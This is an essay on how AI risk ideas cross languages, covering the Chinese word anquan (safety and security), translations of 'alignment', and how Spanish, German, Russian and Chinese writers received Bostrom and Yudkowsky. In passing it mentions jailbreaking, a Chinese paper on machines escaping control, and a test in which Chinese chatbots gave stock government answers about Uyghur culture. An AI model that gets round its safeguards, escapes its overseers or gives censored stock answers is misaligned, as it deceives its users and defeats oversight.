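Before 2023 much less AI risk writing was translated, and people relied on the press and on famous names. DigiChina's 2019 *Translation: Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* is an English version of a Chinese account of why people worry about AI. The main events in that account are Asimov's laws of 1942 and the involvement of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017. French and Italian publishers also used Asimov and Hawking to introduce Bostrom to readers, so the Chinese authors hardly needed a translated book to arrive at the same names.

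Political speeches can carry an idea further than published translations. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read to the European Parliament a one-sentence statement in which hundreds of experts had put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The Parliament's interpreters work in 24 languages, so the statement could reach listeners abroad without a publisher buying translation rights, but it came without the argument for it.

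The third premise was therefore roughly true for a general reader in 2018, but it is false for an official in 2026. It is still nearly true for anyone who wants the debates between specialists rather than their conclusions.

### When one word covers two subjects

Word choice in a translation can also shift the subject. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to signal more attention to crime and national security. Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, uses the renaming to explain a problem in Chinese. The word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so a literal translation renders both names as 人工智能安全研究所 and the change is lost.

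Zhao (2026), in *Not All anquan Is the Same*, borrows a simple way to tell safety from security. Safety is about the harm a system might do to its surroundings, and security is about the harm its surroundings might do to the system. A robot that injures someone because its makers misjudged its sensors is a safety failure, and one that a thief hijacks is a security failure. The two overlap, since a hijacked robot can injure people too. A research field called "security-informed safety" studies this overlap, but its name in Chinese comes out as something like "safety-informed safety" because *anquan* means both.

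Zhao illustrates the problem with an example from self-driving cars. Engineers claim that their car has a safeguard for every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets round the check on software updates and changes how the car perceives the road, which defeats the claim. If the review form has only one heading for 安全 problems, reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete but never ask who might attack the car. Zhao proposes keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*), a word for protective security, for the rest. Laws and standards would keep their official names.

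Zhao anticipates the complaint that 安保 brings to mind guards and embassies, and answers that "firewall" and "sandbox" also came from outside computing. The stronger objection, as he admits, is that the old usage is already in laws, textbooks and degree courses. His examples are also mostly hypothetical. He shows how a reviewer could miss an attack, but gives no case in which the word caused a reviewer to miss one.

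The ambiguity also causes trouble when Chinese texts are translated into English, because the translator has to pick one meaning. DigiChina chose "security" for a paper that discusses Asimov's laws. A 2021 Chinese article on how to keep very advanced AI under control has "Security Risks" in its English title, although most of its contents would count as safety in English.

The choice matters for political reasons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese technology companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, which the English version called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took it as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agreed on guarding against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville disagrees in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He points to standards that China's internet regulator released three months after the pledge, with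 input from ten of the 17 companies. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

Colville's team then asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Two gave a stock answer about the government's good work, and the third named some programmes but added official ones. A model that refuses to discuss the Uyghurs is safer by these standards. This is good evidence that 安全 includes censorship in Chinese regulation. It doesn't show that Chinese scientists who write about losing control of AI use the word to mean censorship. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe leading Chinese AI thinkers who set up their own safety institute.

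The French muddle over *sûreté* and *sécurité* extends beyond the UK government's report. The French version of METR's sample policy translates "safety and security" as *sécurité et sûreté*, while the French description of the European code uses *sûreté et sécurité*. If both keep the English order, the words have swapped meanings. METR based its policy mainly on a draft of that code, so a French reader comparing the two would have good reason to be confused.

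Quebec has a language office for such problems, though its terms have no force in France. On 7 May 2026 the office released an updated French vocabulary of AI with more than 200 concepts, including *débridage* for "jailbreaking", the attempt to get round a model's safeguards. Jean-François Lalonde, a professor who helped with it, points out in Université Laval's *Nommer l'IA en français pour mieux la comprendre, l'encadrer et innover* (2026) that new terms nearly always start in English and that French falls behind without constant updates.

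Rival translations of "alignment" do less harm than one might expect. The Planeta press sheet for Yudkowsky and Soares uses *alineación*, which also means a football team's line-up. A Spanish education journal uses *alineamiento*, a word more familiar from diplomacy. Any Spanish speaker can see that both words express the same idea, and the main problem is that a search for one may miss the other.

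In Russian, Snetkov calls the problem *выравнивание*, "levelling", but switches to *согласование*, "bringing into agreement", when he describes what it consists of. The second word is clearer, and he seems to need it to explain the first. His definition matters more than either word, because he takes alignment to mean building moral values into AI, whereas many English-speaking researchers would accept a system that reliably does what its makers intend, moral or not. A different Russian noun would not have settled this, because English speakers disagree about it too.

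Japanese authors often write "alignment" phonetically, as アライメント, which means nothing to a newcomer until somebody defines it. Authors are therefore free to define it themselves, as Yoshinori Okamoto, who works at a law firm, does in *AI Alignment as Legal Science*. He argues that alignment belongs partly to law because, unlike natural science, it isn't neutral about values.

English speakers find these terms confusing too. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, complain that people use the two terms interchangeably and get confused. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls "alignment" a dangerous word because people in the field use it in several senses. When the term came up on the linguistics blog Language Log (2025), some of the comments were about car wheels. One reader recalled that people misunderstood Yudkowsky's earlier term "friendly AI" because he didn't mean friendly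 in the ordinary sense. Any confusion abroad has to be compared with the confusion among English speakers, and nobody seems to have measured either.

### Do the mistakes match the gap?

Germany is the clearest case of a missing text having a visible effect. When Pilz began his German project, a search of the German web for "longtermism" turned up two articles in major newspapers that portrayed the idea as far from reality and potentially dangerous, but no introduction by anyone who believed in it. A curious German who didn't read English would have learned about longtermism only from its critics. Pilz had heard that the situation was similar in other languages.

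Those Germans got a hostile account of a recent idea, while the original claim predicts a different gap, an outdated and philosophical account. A German translation might not have changed what the journalists wrote, since they can read English, but it could have given their readers something to check the articles against.

The closest match comes from China. In 2021 Huang Tiejun, a leading figure at the Beijing Academy of AI, and six co-authors published the article on "security risks" mentioned above. Their summary of alignment methods draws on *Superintelligence*. They propose giving a machine human values through evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs by selecting the best in each generation. In the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult and conclude that only a software copy of a whole human brain would work. Bostrom discusses both methods in his chapter on giving a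 machine values. By 2021 English-speaking researchers were spending far more effort on human feedback than on either method.

Even here the explanation isn't simple, because Huang and his co-authors also cited *Concrete Problems*, so they knew of newer work. They also had more books to draw on than the table of editions suggests. Chinese translations of *Life 3.0*, *The Precipice* and *Human Compatible* all existed by 2022, and Huang endorsed the last of these. Their other confusion, which doesn't come from Bostrom, is that they use "consciousness" in one place for the ability to learn quickly and in another for whatever lets a machine escape control.

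Zhou Bowen's group makes a different kind of mistake. Its "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" sorts safety methods into three levels. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* questions why training a model to forget things sits on a lower level than training it on feedback, when the two are technically similar. The methods on the ladder come from recent English papers, so a lack of translations can't explain the mistake. The essay's explanation is that such ideas haven't been tested in argument on a forum like LessWrong. Translating forum posts wouldn't fix this, because the benefit comes from having strangers criticize one's own draft.

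Snetkov has the outlook that the claim predicts. He starts from existential risk, explains Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything into paper clips, and contrasts Russell's approach with Yudkowsky's old proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. He then asks which theory of morality should guide the choice of values. But he had read the technical papers, and he says that the engineering side is outside his subject. He teaches philosophy and wrote for a philosophy journal. Someone surveying Russian writing on AI might easily have attributed his outlook to selective translation.

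Spanish critics mostly understand the argument and reject it, or reject the people making it. Diéguez told readers in January that Yudkowsky was famous for having demanded that the big AI research centres close and having suggested bombing those that resisted. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* called for an international moratorium that states would enforce, if necessary with air strikes on illegal data centres. Diéguez's version is harsher than the original, but the original appeared in a mass-market magazine, so a book or forum post would not have been the natural place to check his account.

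In September, six months after the Spanish edition came out, Diéguez was as critical as before. The summary of Diéguez (2026), *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles* ("Containing Silicon Valley and other difficult endeavours"), calls the elite that controls AI the true danger and accuses it of stirring up fear of an apocalypse to escape regulation. He may well mean company bosses, but it is an odd charge to bring against a movement whose best-known book asks governments to shut the work down. In July, Turrent Mena (2026), in *La probabilidad del apocalipsis*, had offered a psychological explanation in the same magazine, that we get used to the dangers we understand and turn those beyond our control into nightmares. *Aceleracionismo, seguridad de la IA y educación* (2025) treats talk of alignment as part of a "technocapitalist" discourse. English-language critics make all three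 points, often in the same words.

Opinion surveys don't settle the question either. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes an earlier survey by Kelley and colleagues of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. People in developed countries mostly expressed worry and futuristic expectations, while people in developing countries were more enthusiastic. South Koreans stressed how useful AI is, although more of the books have been translated into Korean than into almost any other language. Nigerians, whose official language is English, were in the enthusiastic group, so access to the originals doesn't seem to make people worried.

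The surveys couldn't have detected an effect of the books anyway. Suppose 20,000 of South Korea's 52 million people had read one of them, and that Kelley and colleagues questioned an eighth of their sample, or 1,250 people, there. The expected number of readers in the Korean sample is:

1,250 × 20,000 ÷ 52,000,000 ≈ 0.5

A poll sample expected to include only half a reader can't show what readers think. The books could affect public opinion indirectly, through journalists and teachers, but researchers would have to separate that effect from the effect of everything else in the news. The poll questions were also about AI in general. No poll has turned up that compares belief in human extinction from AI between countries with and without the translations.

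The fourth premise therefore has one fairly good example, Huang's article, and several that look right until one asks what the author had read.

### Other causes, and the use of a gap

In China, politics probably explains more than translation does. A company has to pass the regulator's tests before it can launch a model, whatever its engineers have read, and scientists have reasons to avoid contradicting the Party in public. They have more freedom while official policy is unsettled, which may be why Huang could sign the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

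Local research traditions also affect how people understand AI safety. France has engineers who have spent their careers proving that trains and aircraft controls won't fail. *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance*, a case for investment from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, presents this expertise as a national strength, along with a government programme on trustworthy AI for critical systems. Someone with that background will take "AI safety" to mean certification and reliability. A French edition of Yudkowsky might interest them, but they would have to overcome a long habit of thinking about safety in those terms.

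Zhang Bo's views have a similar history. He helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978. He divides AI into a first generation that worked with rules, a second that worked with data, and a third, still to come, that is meant to combine the two and be easier to control. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines once the machines became as clever as us, but had lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He was worried at the time about deepfakes and biased algorithms. These concerns are less philosophical and more immediate than Bostrom's, and he reached them through his own long dispute with deep learning. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a reason to stress present dangers.

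Pilz saw a possible advantage in leaving some writings untranslated. If people in a country would have come up with similar ideas themselves, importing a finished version may deprive everyone of a fresh perspective. A translation also brings the English framing with it, and a small group that has adopted one framing is unlikely to try others.

Two proposals that were not translated from anything on LessWrong are candidates for such local ideas. Zhou's "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. It is easy to remember and gives a government something to ask for, but applying it would require a common unit for safety and capability. Okamoto proposes a "data income" system to collect the data that a legal approach to alignment would need.

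These local ideas probably owe little to the gap in translation, however. Zhou worked in America and his colleagues cite English papers. Okamoto started from an English word. If local ideas can flourish among people who read the originals, withholding translations from everyone else isn't needed to protect them, and it leaves fewer people able to contribute. A lack of translations is more likely to help where a community is very new, which is the case Pilz had in mind.

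### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Comparing attitudes in two countries can't show how the selection of translations affected understanding of AI risk. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) describes a survey that asked Germans and Chinese about imaginary futures with AI, expecting Germans to be more critical. The two countries were chosen because participants were easy to recruit there, as the paper acknowledges. Germany and China differ in politics, press, schooling and language as well as in books, so any of these could explain a difference in attitudes.

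The staggered release of *If Anyone Builds It* offers something better. It reached Spanish readers in March 2026, and no French edition has turned up. A researcher could collect newspaper articles on AI risk in both languages from the six months before and after that March, and have coders who don't know the purpose of the study mark which articles explain that training can produce goals nobody intended. The effect of the translation is then the change in Spanish minus the change in French:

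effect = (Spanish after − Spanish before) − (French after − French before)

Suppose the share of such articles rose from 10 to 25 per cent in Spanish and from 10 to 18 per cent in French. The book's apparent effect is 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points, because eight points of the rise would probably have happened without it. The subtraction removes the effect of news that reaches both countries, such as a rogue AI incident. It doesn't remove the effect of a Spanish scandal in the same month, and Planeta may have bought the book because Spanish interest was already growing.

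Comparing Taiwan with mainland China would help separate the effects of politics from those of language, because they have very different governments but share most of a written language, though not a script. Confusion about 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", is probably due to the word itself if it appears in both places, and to the regulator if it appears only on the mainland.

One could test the effect of knowing English by comparing people in the same country who do and don't read it. The table of ideas implies that in a 2022 survey, Koreans who read no English would have known about convergent subgoals almost as well as those who did, but would have lagged on unintended goals, which no Korean book yet explained. If they had lagged equally on both, the cause would more likely have been education or interest, since people who read English easily tend to have more of each. That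 survey is no longer possible for Korean, but it still is for French.

An experiment would be cheaper than any of these. A few hundred French speakers could be randomly assigned to read either a good translation of an essay on unintended goals or an essay of the same length on something else, then answer questions on all eight ideas a month later. The results would show what a translation does for someone who reads it, but not how many people would have picked it up on their own. That may be the larger problem, judging by the experience of the Slovak volunteer who spent a year on the Sequences.
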